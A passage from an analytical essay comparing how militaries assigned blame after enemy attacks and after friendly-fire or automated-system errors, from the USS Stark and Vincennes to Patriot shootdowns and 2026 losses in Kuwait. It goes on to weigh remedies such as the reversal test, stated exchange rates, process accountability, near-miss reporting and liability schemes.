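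Sharp concluded that the ship could have defended itself without taking the first hit. His review recommended courts-martial for Brindel and for Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, who had been in charge of the combat centre. Admiral Frank Kelso, the Atlantic Fleet commander, chose a milder procedure without a trial. He noted that the attack had come from an unexpected source, that both men had fought heroically to save the ship, and that a long trial would add to the families' grief. Each man accepted responsibility in writing for the ship's lack of readiness and received a letter of reprimand. Brindel retired at a lower rank, which cost him about $100,000 in expected pension, and Moncrief resigned after eight years' service with no pension.

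Brindel suffered more than these formal penalties. More than a month before Kelso acted, an admiral told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that Brindel's career was over and asked what more the Navy needed to do to him.

Brindel complained that the investigation "didn't go high enough", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe Didn't Go 'High Enough'*. The chief of naval operations had endorsed the investigation's focus on the ship, and wrote that the Navy was separately examining larger questions about the chain of command.

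On 3 July 1988, less than a year after the reprimands, the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats. The airliner had just taken off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, and all 290 people aboard died. Captain Will Rogers authorised the launch because he believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards his ship. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending.

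Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, suggested that stress and expectation had led the crew to misread their data, and he recommended no discipline. The Secretary of Defense approved the findings, as modified by senior officers, in a memorandum reproduced in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The Pentagon also dropped a proposed letter of censure for one officer. Rogers stayed in command until 1989 and later received the Legion of Merit for his time in the post, with a citation that did not mention the airliner.

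The Navy ended two careers over the 37 deaths on the Stark and none over the 290 on the airliner. If formal punishment were the only kind of blame, a captain comparing the two cases would conclude that the blame ratio was close to zero. But the inquiries found different kinds of fault. Sharp found empty posts and officers who had not informed themselves, whereas Fogarty found people at their posts who misunderstood what they saw during a fight. The Navy might have punished Rogers if half his crew had been away from their posts when the ship shot down the airliner. The dead on the Stark were also American sailors, while those on the airliner were civilians, most of them from Iran, which the Navy was fighting that morning.

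### Korean Air 007 and Mathias Rust

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed over Kamchatka and Sakhalin, and killed all 269 people aboard. The pilot fired on orders from the ground, so people made the decision at every stage. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, concluded in 1993 that Soviet commanders had assumed the aircraft was an American reconnaissance plane and had not done all they could to identify it.

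Moscow at first denied knowing what had happened to the aircraft and then defended shooting it down. No officer is known to have faced consequences for it. Anatoly Kornukov, the officer at a Sakhalin air base who passed on the order to destroy the aircraft, became commander of the Russian air force in 1998.

On 28 May 1987, eleven days after the attack on the Stark, an 18-year-old West German named Mathias Rust flew a small Cessna from Helsinki to Moscow and landed beside Red Square. Soviet radar had picked him up near the coast and a fighter pilot had seen his aircraft, though people often describe the flight as undetected. Controllers further along the route mistook his plane for a friendly one. Nobody gave an order to stop him, and the flight caused no deaths.

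Within two days the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, removed the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, and the head of the air defence forces, Alexander Koldunov. Many more officers lost their posts, hundreds by some estimates.

Judged by deaths, this is backwards. Shooting Rust down would have killed an unarmed teenager and saved nobody, so a neutral judge would have wanted the air defences to hold fire. The Soviet leadership punished its officers for the humiliation. The blame ratio can't be calculated for the pair because Rust's flight caused no deaths.

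Politics also explains much of the contrast. Yuri Andropov led the Soviet Union in 1983, at one of the tensest points of the Cold War, and admitting a mistake would have handed his opponents a victory. Gorbachev wanted to weaken generals who resisted his reforms, and Rust's flight gave him an excuse to replace them. After the dismissals, officers could see that letting an intruder reach Red Square would end careers, but they could not tell whether Gorbachev would have forgiven them for shooting down another airliner.

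### Two losses in Kuwait within a day

During the American and Israeli war against Iran, both kinds of loss occurred in Kuwait within a day. Just before 10 a.m. on 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone struck an American command post at Port Shuaiba and killed six soldiers. About 21 hours later, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E jets.

The port's defenders never had the choice of letting a gun fire automatically, because no radar detected the drone and no alarm sounded. The decisions that mattered were where to put the soldiers and what protection to give them. Planners had moved them to the port because they thought Iran was unlikely to attack it, according to *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*, an ABC News report carried by KJLH. The unit asked for more protection against drones in the week before the strike but never received it,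 according to IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait*. The same article describes a wounded officer's complaint that a commanding general had dismissed at least three warnings. Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of Associated Press reporting, adds that the generals who oversaw the unit were following orders from higher headquarters.

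The Army's heavily redacted report, nearly 400 pages long, reached the press in December 2026. It concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent the deaths, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The unredacted parts assign no blame and recommend no discipline, but they recommend commendations for soldiers who responded to the attack. Some sworn statements in the report contradict its conclusion.

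An official told the Associated Press that the US Army's investigators had set out to establish facts rather than wrongdoing, which would have required a different approach (*US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*, The Times of Israel). In the Stark inquiry, by contrast, Sharp named the captain and three other officers as parties, held formal hearings and let them consult counsel. An inquiry that starts by naming people is much more likely to end by blaming them, so the choice of procedure can largely determine the outcome before anyone hears the evidence.

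Relatives of the dead and several survivors rejected the Army's account, and some asked for an outside investigation. Like the victims in the game played over a dollar, they did not excuse an omission.

Less is public about the jets. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and that all six crew members ejected safely (Ryan, *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*). Sources told the Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti pilot in an F/A-18 fired three missiles, which would mean that a person made this error too. *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (Daily Beast, 2026), which relays the Journal's account, adds that Kuwaiti forces were already on edge after the drone strike when their radar showed jets approaching. Reuters could not independently confirm the story, according to the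 Greek site Zougla (*Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*).

Kuwait accepted responsibility, and American officials thanked its forces for helping with the rescue. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US Congressional Research Service still listed the three aircraft as lost to friendly fire. Neither government has announced a punishment. The United States depended on Kuwaiti bases during the war, so it had an obvious reason not to press for one.

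Neither loss is known to have ended a career, so this pair supports neither prediction. The losses were also unequal, and there might have been more pressure to name the Kuwaiti pilot if he had killed all six Americans in the jets.

A similar pair of losses occurred in Kabul in 2021, although the second came from a drone strike rather than air defence. On 26 August a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. Three days later an American drone struck a car that officers believed was carrying another bomb, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. Military investigators later concluded that the airport bombing could not have been prevented.

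Lieutenant General Sami Said, who reviewed the drone strike, found poor communication and warned of confirmation bias, because the strike team had been too quick to fit what it saw to its intelligence. He found no misconduct or negligence, and said the strike had to be judged in the context of the threat reports the team was receiving at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon watchdog finds no misconduct in deadly Afghan drone strike* (2021). A Pentagon spokesman cited the same context when he announced that nobody would be punished, Military Times' *No military personnel will be punished for Afghanistan air strike* (2021) reported. A recent loss caused by the enemy had helped to excuse the team's error.

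### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A person chose the target in nearly all these cases. The closest recorded case to automatic fire involved the Patriot air-defence missile during the invasion of Iraq.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado returning to base. The battery's computer classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft did not answer an electronic request to identify itself. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

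The British board of inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence. It criticised the system's criteria for recognising such missiles, and the crew's training, which had not prepared them for false alarms. It also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. Humans formally approved the launch, but they had little besides the computer's label to base that decision on.

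On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). The computer displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer told the crew to ready their launchers but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired by itself once the launchers were ready.

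A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The Army credited Patriot with stopping nine Iraqi missiles during the war, so officials could defend its use despite the three deaths attributed to it.

No discipline became public against either Patriot crew or anyone who had approved the software or the firing rules. That is consistent with automation shielding officials from blame, but the Navy also punished no one for the Vincennes shootdown, even though the crew had misread a working machine. The Patriot crews were at war, had followed their rules and had killed by accident, and any of these facts could have protected them even if no computer had been involved.

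### USS Gettysburg

USS Gettysburg, a cruiser with the same type of combat system as the Vincennes, joined the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea in December 2024. Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December, after a Houthi attack, the cruiser fired two missiles at American jets approaching the carrier to land. The first missile destroyed an F/A-18, whose two crew members ejected in time. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

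The captain decided to shoot because his team had identified the jets as anti-ship missiles. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the network linking ships and aircraft had failed for about three hours that evening and that the system for telling friend from foe had repeatedly broken down. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch did not know that the identification system wasn't working. The cruiser had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group.

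Even so, the investigators blamed the captain. They called his decision neither reasonable nor prudent, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, and said that action at several levels could have prevented the shot. The vice admiral in charge of the fleet wrote that he himself had failed to assess the accumulated risk.

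It is hard to tell what consequences the captain, Justin Hodges, faced. Some reports say that the Navy "relieved" him in January 2025, a term that can mean either a dismissal or a routine handover to a successor. According to Military.com's *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025), the Navy said that Hodges was leaving on schedule after almost two years in the post. The Navy has since said that it took action against all the operators involved, which could range from making a sailor requalify for his watch to proceedings under military law, but it refuses to say what action each person faced.

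The airmen thought this was too little. One of them described the ejection to his squadron, and the account reached social media. Investigators attributed the leak to anger that nobody was preventing a repeat and that nobody seemed to be held accountable.

In February 2025, the carrier itself collided with a merchant ship near Port Said. Nobody was hurt, but the Navy removed the carrier's captain within days because of "a loss of confidence in his ability to command", according to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). He had navigated badly in ordinary traffic. The captain who had fired at his own side in a battle served in the same group during the same deployment, and his mistake killed no one either, but the Navy did not publicly dismiss him. The Navy seems to tolerate mistakes under fire more than mistakes of seamanship,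 which would protect a captain whose gun hits the wrong aircraft during an attack.

### Ukraine International Flight 752

Iran did imprison people for an error by its own forces. Early on 8 January 2020, it fired missiles at bases in Iraq housing American troops and put its air defences on alert for retaliation. A few hours later, a Revolutionary Guards unit near Tehran fired two missiles at a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off, killing all 176 people aboard.

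Iran's civil aviation authority blamed a chain of human errors. The crew had moved their launcher and not realigned it, so their screen showed the airliner approaching from the wrong direction. The operator mistook it for a hostile missile, could not reach his commanders and fired without the required authorisation. A Canadian government team found no evidence that anyone had planned to shoot the airliner down, but held senior Iranian officials responsible for leaving the airspace open and supervising the battery poorly.

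After three days of denials and an outcry at home, Iran admitted what had happened. A military court tried ten people. In 2023 it sentenced the commander of the missile unit to at least ten years in prison and the other nine to between one and three years. Many of the victims' families called the trial a sham that spared those in charge. The head of the Guards' aerospace force, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, publicly accepted full responsibility in 2020 but kept his post until an Israeli strike killed him in 2025.

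Human approval was therefore required, and the man who broke this rule went to prison. He and his colleagues took blame that might otherwise have gone to their superiors, though he was not fully a moral crumple zone because he controlled the launcher. Most of the dead were Iranians or people of Iranian origin, and their relatives could protest in Tehran as well as abroad, whereas the relatives of those killed on Iran Air 655 had no vote or influence in the United States.

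### Whether punishment changed later decisions

Commentators often claim that Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, fired without waiting because he had seen Brindel, the captain of the Stark, lose his career for waiting.

The attack on the Stark led the Navy to revise its rules for ships in the Gulf. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the Vincennes report that the new rules had stressed to captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first and that they had an unambiguous responsibility to protect their ships and crews.

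But the effect of punishment is hard to isolate, because Rogers knew that 37 sailors had died, that the rules had changed and that the Navy had reprimanded two officers. Any of these might have made him quicker to fire, and only the third concerns blame. He defended his decision as necessary to protect his ship, which fits all three. He was also in a gun battle at the time and had received warnings about Iranian fighters.

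A second captain, David Carlson of the nearby frigate USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft. He knew about the Stark's officers and served under the same rules, but he judged that it was not a threat. The comparison is imperfect because his ship was not the one exchanging fire with gunboats, but it shows that fear of sharing Brindel's fate was not enough by itself to make a captain shoot.

Ships' logs might provide better evidence. If captains switched their guns to automatic mode soon after the attack in May 1987, they were probably responding to the danger. A further shift to automatic mode after the reprimands in late July, with no new attack or change in the rules, would suggest that they feared punishment. No such comparison appears to have been published.

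In the Soviet case the influence ran in the opposite direction. According to a widely repeated account, after shooting down the Korean airliner the Soviet command forbade its forces to fire on civilian aircraft without top-level permission. When Rust crossed the coast, the defence minister and other senior commanders were in East Berlin with Gorbachev. Moscow had adopted this caution probably because of the outrage abroad. It had punished nobody for the 269 deaths, but officers who obeyed the rule, or who worked in a system slowed by it, lost their posts over Rust.

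The Army also changed its procedures after the Tornado loss. According to Scharre, Patriot crews began keeping their launchers on stand-by so that the system could not fire by itself. The Army had therefore reduced automation after its own system failed, again with no known punishment. The new procedure failed ten days later when an officer ordered the launchers to readiness, apparently without realising that this removed the only barrier to automatic firing.

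In Kuwait, the jets were shot down less than a day after the drone strike. No inquiry had started, so the Kuwaiti pilot can't have been reacting to anyone's punishment. If the deaths at the port affected him, they did so by alarming him or by making his side determined not to let another attack through.

In these sequences, a serious loss changed the rules or the mood whether or not anyone was punished. The best documented way that one loss affected the next decision was through revised orders. An official who follows a revised order may seem to fear blame when he is only obeying it, although blame avoidance may have shaped the order.

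### What so few cases can show

The cases lean towards harsher treatment of failures to defend. Two of the four losses to an enemy (loosely counting Rust's flight) led to known sanctions. Of the eight own-side errors (counting the two Patriot shootdowns separately), one led to prison sentences and one to sanctions that the Navy won't describe.

That difference could easily be chance. Assigning four sanctions at random among the twelve cases would put at least two on enemy losses about 41% of the time.

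The pattern also depends on which cases are included. In 1994, American fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed 26 people. The Air Force court-martialled an officer from the radar aircraft controlling the area, and the court acquitted him. In 2000, suicide bombers in a boat killed 17 sailors aboard USS Cole. The Navy did not formally punish its captain, but later removed him from the promotion list. Including these two cases would blur the pattern further, because one officer was prosecuted over an own-side error and the other's career stalled after an enemy attack.

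Other explanations fit about as well as the kind of loss, including whether the unit was in combat. The Vincennes, both Patriot batteries, Port Shuaiba and the drone team in Kabul were in or close to combat, and nobody involved is known to have been formally punished. The Stark and the Soviet air defences in 1987 were not in a battle, and careers ended in both cases. The Korean airliner is an exception, because those who shot it down were at peace and went unpunished.

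The nationality of the dead may also help explain who was punished. Governments tended to be lenient when the dead were foreigners from a hostile or distant country, and Iran was harsher when many of the dead were Iranian. Port Shuaiba is an exception, because the dead were the US Army's own soldiers and nobody has yet been disciplined.

The record also omits much of what officials fear. An officer can lose a promotion without any public finding, and armed forces often keep reprimands secret. Famous disasters don't show how superiors treat captains whose guns nearly hit a friendly aircraft, or whose defences reacted slowly to a missile that happened to miss.

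These cases offer little evidence about what happens to the official who chooses between human approval and automatic fire. Sharp's inquiry faulted the Stark's officers for leaving the ship and its gun unready, but not for a general policy of manual fire. No one is known to have been punished for authorising Patriot's automatic mode. A senior official who looked only at this history might expect no penalty for either policy, so fear of punishment would give him no reason to prefer one. An officer on watch would learn that the Navy is more likely to forgive a mistaken shot in battle than an unmanned post.

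| Case | Kind of loss | System and who decided | Deaths | Finding | Known sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air 007, 1983 | Own-side error | Soviet fighter; commanders ordered the shot | 269 | Commanders assumed a spy plane and did too little to identify it | None |
| USS Stark, 1987 | Enemy loss | Automatic gun on stand-by; crew did not fire | 37 | Ship unready, posts unmanned | Two reprimands; both officers left the Navy |
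| Rust's flight, 1987 | Failure to stop an intruder | Radar tracked him; nobody ordered a shot | 0 | Air defences failed to act | Defence minister, air defence chief and many others removed |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Own-side error | Aegis data correct on altitude; captain authorised the shot | 290 | Crew misread data under stress | None; captain later decorated |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Own-system failure | Computer misclassified the jet; crew fired | 2 | Faulty criteria and training; crew followed the rules | None public |
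| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Own-system failure | System fired in automatic mode | 1 | False missile track; operators trained to trust the software | None public |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Own-side error | Misaligned launcher; operator fired without permission | 176 | Chain of human errors | Ten people sentenced to prison |
| Kabul airport bombing, 2021 | Enemy loss | Troops guarding a gate | About 180 | Not preventable | None |
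| Kabul drone strike, 2021 | Own-side error | Officers chose the target | 10 | Poor communication; no negligence | None |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Own-side error | Faulty identification equipment; captain decided to fire | 0 | Captain's decision imprudent; preventable at several levels | Some, undisclosed; captain left on schedule |
| Port Shuaiba, 2026 | Enemy loss | Radar did not detect the drone; commanders had placed troops there | 6 | "Every effort" made; no blame assigned | None recommended |
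| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Own-side error | Kuwaiti pilot reportedly fired | 0 | Mistaken identity; no full findings public | None announced |

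## Whether both losses can be judged by one standard

The inquiries into the Stark and Port Shuaiba followed very different procedures, and an official who allows or forbids automatic fire can't know in advance which kind he would face. Some proposals for a common standard would change how he compares the two losses, while others would change the inquiries, reporting rules and lawsuits he fears. People who think deaths caused by a defender's own system deserve extra weight can also support most of these proposals, since a government can count each such death as 1.5 deaths as consistently as it can count it as one.

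### Reversing the default

Officials may prefer human approval simply because the fleet already uses it. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to detect this status quo bias. They cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Both groups were offered six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with more reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% kept their less reliable service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

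Under the reversal test, someone who thinks that changing a quantity would do harm should ask whether changing it the other way would also do harm. If so, they have to explain why the present value happens to be the best one, because few of the possible values can be. Suppose a ship's gun fires automatically only at objects above a certain speed. An admiral who opposes lowering that speed should say whether he would raise it. If he would do neither, he may still have a good reason. Bostrom and Ord accept that the disadvantages of a change can outweigh its benefits, or that it can carry a risk of large losses.

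The choice between manual and automatic mode is not a matter of degree, so a second version of the test suits it better than the basic one. Suppose poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and doctors offset the damage with a therapy that permanently raises intelligence. Years later the poison clears. Hardly anyone would want to poison the water again to stop people becoming cleverer, which suggests that the therapy would have been worthwhile even without the poison.

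In a naval version, enemy jamming slows a fleet's operators, and the admiral allows automatic fire to keep losses from rising. When the jamming ends, he must decide whether to return to human approval. Returning would mean three more deaths a year in case A and three fewer in case B. If he rejected automatic fire in case A before the jamming but would keep it afterwards, he favours whichever mode is already in use.

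The test can't detect other distortions. An official who counts each own-system death as 2.5 enemy deaths will reject automatic fire in case A whatever the default is. He passes the test whether the 2.5 is his moral view or his guess at how a board of inquiry would weigh the deaths. Bostrom and Ord also apply the test only to consequences and leave open whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. Clarke (2016) argues that a defender of the status quo has another way to answer the test, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believed.

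No one appears to have tested the method in an experiment on officials, and a similar exercise made the language models in Lee and colleagues' study more biased.

### Seeing both options at once

A simpler method is to show the official both options on one page, with the expected deaths of each kind under human approval beside those under automatic fire. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) tested whether this kind of display makes moral judgments more consistent. In its main study, 1,313 people judged pairs of morally equivalent cases and then had a chance to answer again. The first time, they judged 62% of the pairs inconsistently. Those who then saw each pair together on one screen reduced their inconsistency by an average of 38%, compared with 23% for those who saw the cases one at a time again. Asking people to check their own consistency made no clear further difference. When the cases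 were side by side, a quarter of the inconsistent answers did not change.

More consistent people don't necessarily agree with each other. Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, gave 300 people online a story about a runaway railway car. In one group, 75.5% would divert the car, killing one worker to save three. In another, only 41% would drop a man through a trapdoor into the car's path, killing him to save five. A third group saw both emergencies at once and had time for only one action. In that group, 45% dropped the man, 18.1% diverted the car, and 37.2% did nothing. Comparing the two cases seems to have pushed people towards either counting lives or refusing to kill anyone, although the rise in inaction, from 24.5% in the diversion story, fell just short of statistical significance.

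An official who sees both columns may therefore choose the lower total or adopt a firm rule against any gun that could kill a friendly pilot. Asking him to write down his reasons might not help. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but didn't change their preference between action and inaction.

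The display also has no effect on blame unless the people who later judge the official see it too. A board of inquiry normally examines one loss on its own, which is when people judge least consistently. A navy could require the board to start from the page the official saw.

### Writing down an exchange rate

A government could go further and state, before any incident, how many deaths from enemy attack automatic fire must prevent to justify one additional death from an own-system failure. Automatic fire prevents two deaths for each one it adds in case A and half a death in case B, so any rate between 0.5 and 2 gives the same decisions as the neutral judge's. Ministers who disagree about the figure may therefore agree on which defences to adopt. The official rejects both defences at a rate of 3 and adopts both at 0.4.

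Stating the rate also shows how precise the estimates need to be. If the rate is 1.5 and automatic fire adds three deaths a year, it must prevent more than 4.5 deaths a year. If the engineers' estimates run from 5 to 8, the official can decide at once, but if they run from 3 to 6, he needs more tests.

The main advantage is that the government commits itself to a rate before anyone knows who will die or who will be blamed. After a mistaken shot, the official can point to that rate, and the inquiry can examine whether his estimates were honest and whether he skipped an easy precaution. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons refers only to "acceptable levels" of failure, which doesn't give an official this protection.

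The number is hard to find because people don't seem to have a stable one. Ritov and Baron's students gave very different ratios depending on how they recorded their answers. In the railway stories, more people would kill one to save three than to save five, because the method of killing was different. A survey about automatic guns could therefore produce almost any ratio, depending on its wording.

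An official who knows the estimates can also choose the rate that gives the result he wants. To keep manual mode in case A, he can set the rate at 2.1. A minister could prevent this by fixing one rate for several weapons before seeing any estimates. But the minister might well refuse, since publishing the rate would show every bereaved family that the government had planned for such deaths. Keeping the rate secret would leave the official exposed to public anger.

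### Judging how an official decided

Outcomes are a poor guide to whether an official chose well. In case A, automatic fire cuts expected deaths from 11 a year to 8. If deaths occurred independently at those average rates, a year of automatic fire would still be deadlier than a year of human approval about one time in five. Real deaths come in groups, as when one missile kills dozens of sailors, so luck matters even more. People find it hard to ignore luck. In a 1988 study by Baron and John Hershey, subjects thought worse of a doctor's decision to operate when the patient died than when the patient survived, although the doctor had known the same facts each time.

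Process accountability means judging an official by how he decided, for example by whether he looked for evidence on both losses and compared them fairly. If superiors did this, the blame ratio would matter much less, because an official who had decided carefully would not be blamed for a death of either kind. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed when accountability reduces bias and when it makes bias worse. They concluded that people think more self-critically when they know in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. A naval officer's situation usually doesn't meet the last condition, because he has a fair idea of what his admiral wants to hear.

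Later tests were less favourable. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found that process accountability improved judgment in fairly simple tasks but not in more complex ones. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a ten-month forecasting tournament in which 1,850 people answered questions such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They judged some forecasters only on accuracy. They judged others on process, half by measures such as how often they updated their forecasts and half by how useful other forecasters found their explanations.

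The researchers scored accuracy by the squared error of each forecast, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the worst possible). The combined forecasts scored 0.277 for people judged on accuracy, 0.330 for people judged on process, and 0.297 for people judged on both. However, process accountability produced explanations that were more helpful to other people.

Judging by results suits the tournament better than it suits a navy. Forecasters could answer up to 137 questions and regularly learned how they had done, whereas an official may see one mistaken shot in his career, or none. Judging him on that one event would mostly reward luck. His superiors could instead score his forecasts of frequent events, such as how many false alarms the software will raise in the next exercise.

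Process accountability can also lead people to try to please their audience. In *Do the Right Thing*, a simulated meeting with advertising agency professionals, accountability sometimes led them to stress the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, even if it was not the most accurate. An admiral's staff might likewise compile a thick file supporting whichever mode the admiral already prefers.

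### The same inquiry after both losses

A symmetrical inquiry would have the same rules, standard of fault and power to name individuals after a loss caused by the enemy as after a mistaken shot. It would also have to state what would probably have happened if the defence had been in the other mode, including how many deaths a slow or withheld response had caused.

That finding addresses one likely source of omission bias, which is that people see omissions as less of a cause. Kordes-de Vaal (1996), in *Intention and the omission bias*, traced the bias to this perception, as Cushman and Young did, and concluded that it also makes the results of omissions seem less intended. Oda (2022) describes another hypothesis, that people judge omissions leniently because omissions leave little public evidence of wrongdoing. A published finding on delay would supply some of that evidence. It might also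 change what officials choose to do. *The omission strategy*, by the researchers who ran the game played over a dollar, argues that people choose omissions because of how others judge them, so changing the judgments should change the choices.

Recent American rules on drones show how easily reporting can cover losses from acting but miss losses from holding back. A law of December 2025 lets trained state and local police disable or seize dangerous drones. They must report each use to the federal government within 48 hours, giving the time, place, threat, method and known effects, according to Fox Rothschild's *Counter Drone Technology Coming to Your Town* (2026). They don't have to report damage done by a drone they left alone as part of this. The implementing rule also requires a report at the end of any operation the police had announced in advance, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ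 and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains, so some decisions to hold back will leave a record. A report to Congress after the first year covers both kinds of loss better. It must list aviation incidents caused by counter-drone equipment and consider wider powers if police can't fully protect critical infrastructure, according to the airport association AAAE's *Drone Mitigation Authorities Included for State and Local Law Enforcement*.

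Harsher inquiries into deaths caused by the enemy could improve one navy's decisions and worsen another's. If they doubled the blame for each such death, the blame ratio would halve. An official whose ratio fell from 3 to 1.5 would now adopt the life-saving defence in case A and still reject the harmful one in case B. But an official whose ratio started at 0.6, because the contractor took most of the blame for mistaken shots, would fall to 0.3 and adopt the harmful defence in case B.

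In a long war, a navy also couldn't hold a full inquiry after every successful attack. It would have to select cases, and its admirals would have an interest in which ones it selected.

### Reporting near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ridge after a similar misunderstanding of an approach clearance, but the warning never reached TWA. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of such incidents from pilots, controllers and others, and it removes names before sharing the reports. NASA runs the system because crews were unlikely to confess to the aviation regulator, which could suspend their licences. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days, although this protection doesn't cover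 accidents or crimes.

An equivalent for automatic defences would record both the times a gun nearly fired on a friendly aircraft and the times a crew was too slow to stop a missile that happened to miss. Near misses are useful because losses are rare. Three mistaken shots in a year are compatible with an underlying average of between about 0.6 and 8.8 a year. Sixty near misses in a year are compatible with an average of between about 46 and 77, which is a much narrower range in proportion to the count. An official who knows roughly how many near misses occur for each death can then estimate the danger much better than from deaths alone.

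The counter-drone rule has a weak version of this protection. Crowell & Moring notes that a police agency faces no penalty for its first procedural violation if it acted in good faith and reports itself. This covers missed paperwork and notifications, but a crew would need stronger protection before it admitted to aiming at a friendly helicopter.

Reports may also cover mostly one kind of error. A crew that almost kills its own pilots will remember it, but a crew that takes nine seconds over a decision that should take five may never know it was slow. These records would make automatic fire look more dangerous than it is, unless the navy also took reaction times from the ship's computers. Secrecy is another obstacle, because a list of slow responses would help an enemy plan an attack.

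### Compensation for vaccine injuries

Lawsuits can also distort a manufacturer's decisions, as in the earlier example of the two polio vaccines. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several American manufacturers out of the market. Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation scheme for childhood vaccines. Injured people first bring a claim against the government in a special court, where they don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. A tax on each dose pays for the awards. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the law also bars lawsuits claiming that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine.

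The scheme removes most of a manufacturer's reason to withhold a vaccine that saves far more children than it harms, and compensates the families of children who are harmed. It also removes a reason to improve the vaccine. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Bruesewitz*, warned that nobody would be left to make manufacturers keep up with advances in science.

In military defence, the American government and its contractors already have much protection from lawsuits, but victims have no matching right to payment. A fund could pay families like those in the hypothetical airliner incident without requiring proof of fault. It wouldn't make officials more reluctant to use automatic fire unless the payments came from their own budgets.

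### The SAFETY Act

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 to protect sellers of anti-terrorism technology, so that the threat of liability would not deter them, according to the Department of Homeland Security. The Act created a federal claim against sellers in place of suits under state law (Congressional Research Service, 2008).

Under the United States Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), the Secretary of Homeland Security decides which anti-terrorism products qualify for limits on liability. One criterion is how much risk the public would face if nobody deployed the product, so the law explicitly counts harm by omission. For a qualifying product, courts can't award punitive damages, and the seller's total liability can't exceed the insurance that the government requires it to hold. If the Secretary has also approved the product after a safety review,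 courts presume that the seller has the legal defence available to government contractors. A victim can overcome this presumption only by showing that the seller acted fraudulently or with wilful misconduct when giving the Secretary information.

The liability cap can discourage precautions. Suppose a company sells a counter-drone system for a stadium, and a mistaken interception during an attack would cause $900 million in damages. Better software would cut the yearly chance of this from 2% to 1% and cost $5 million a year. Without a cap, the software saves the company an expected $9 million a year in damages, which is more than it costs. If the law caps liability at $300 million, the expected saving is only $3 million a year, and the company does better not to buy the software. The Secretary's safety review is then the main safeguard.

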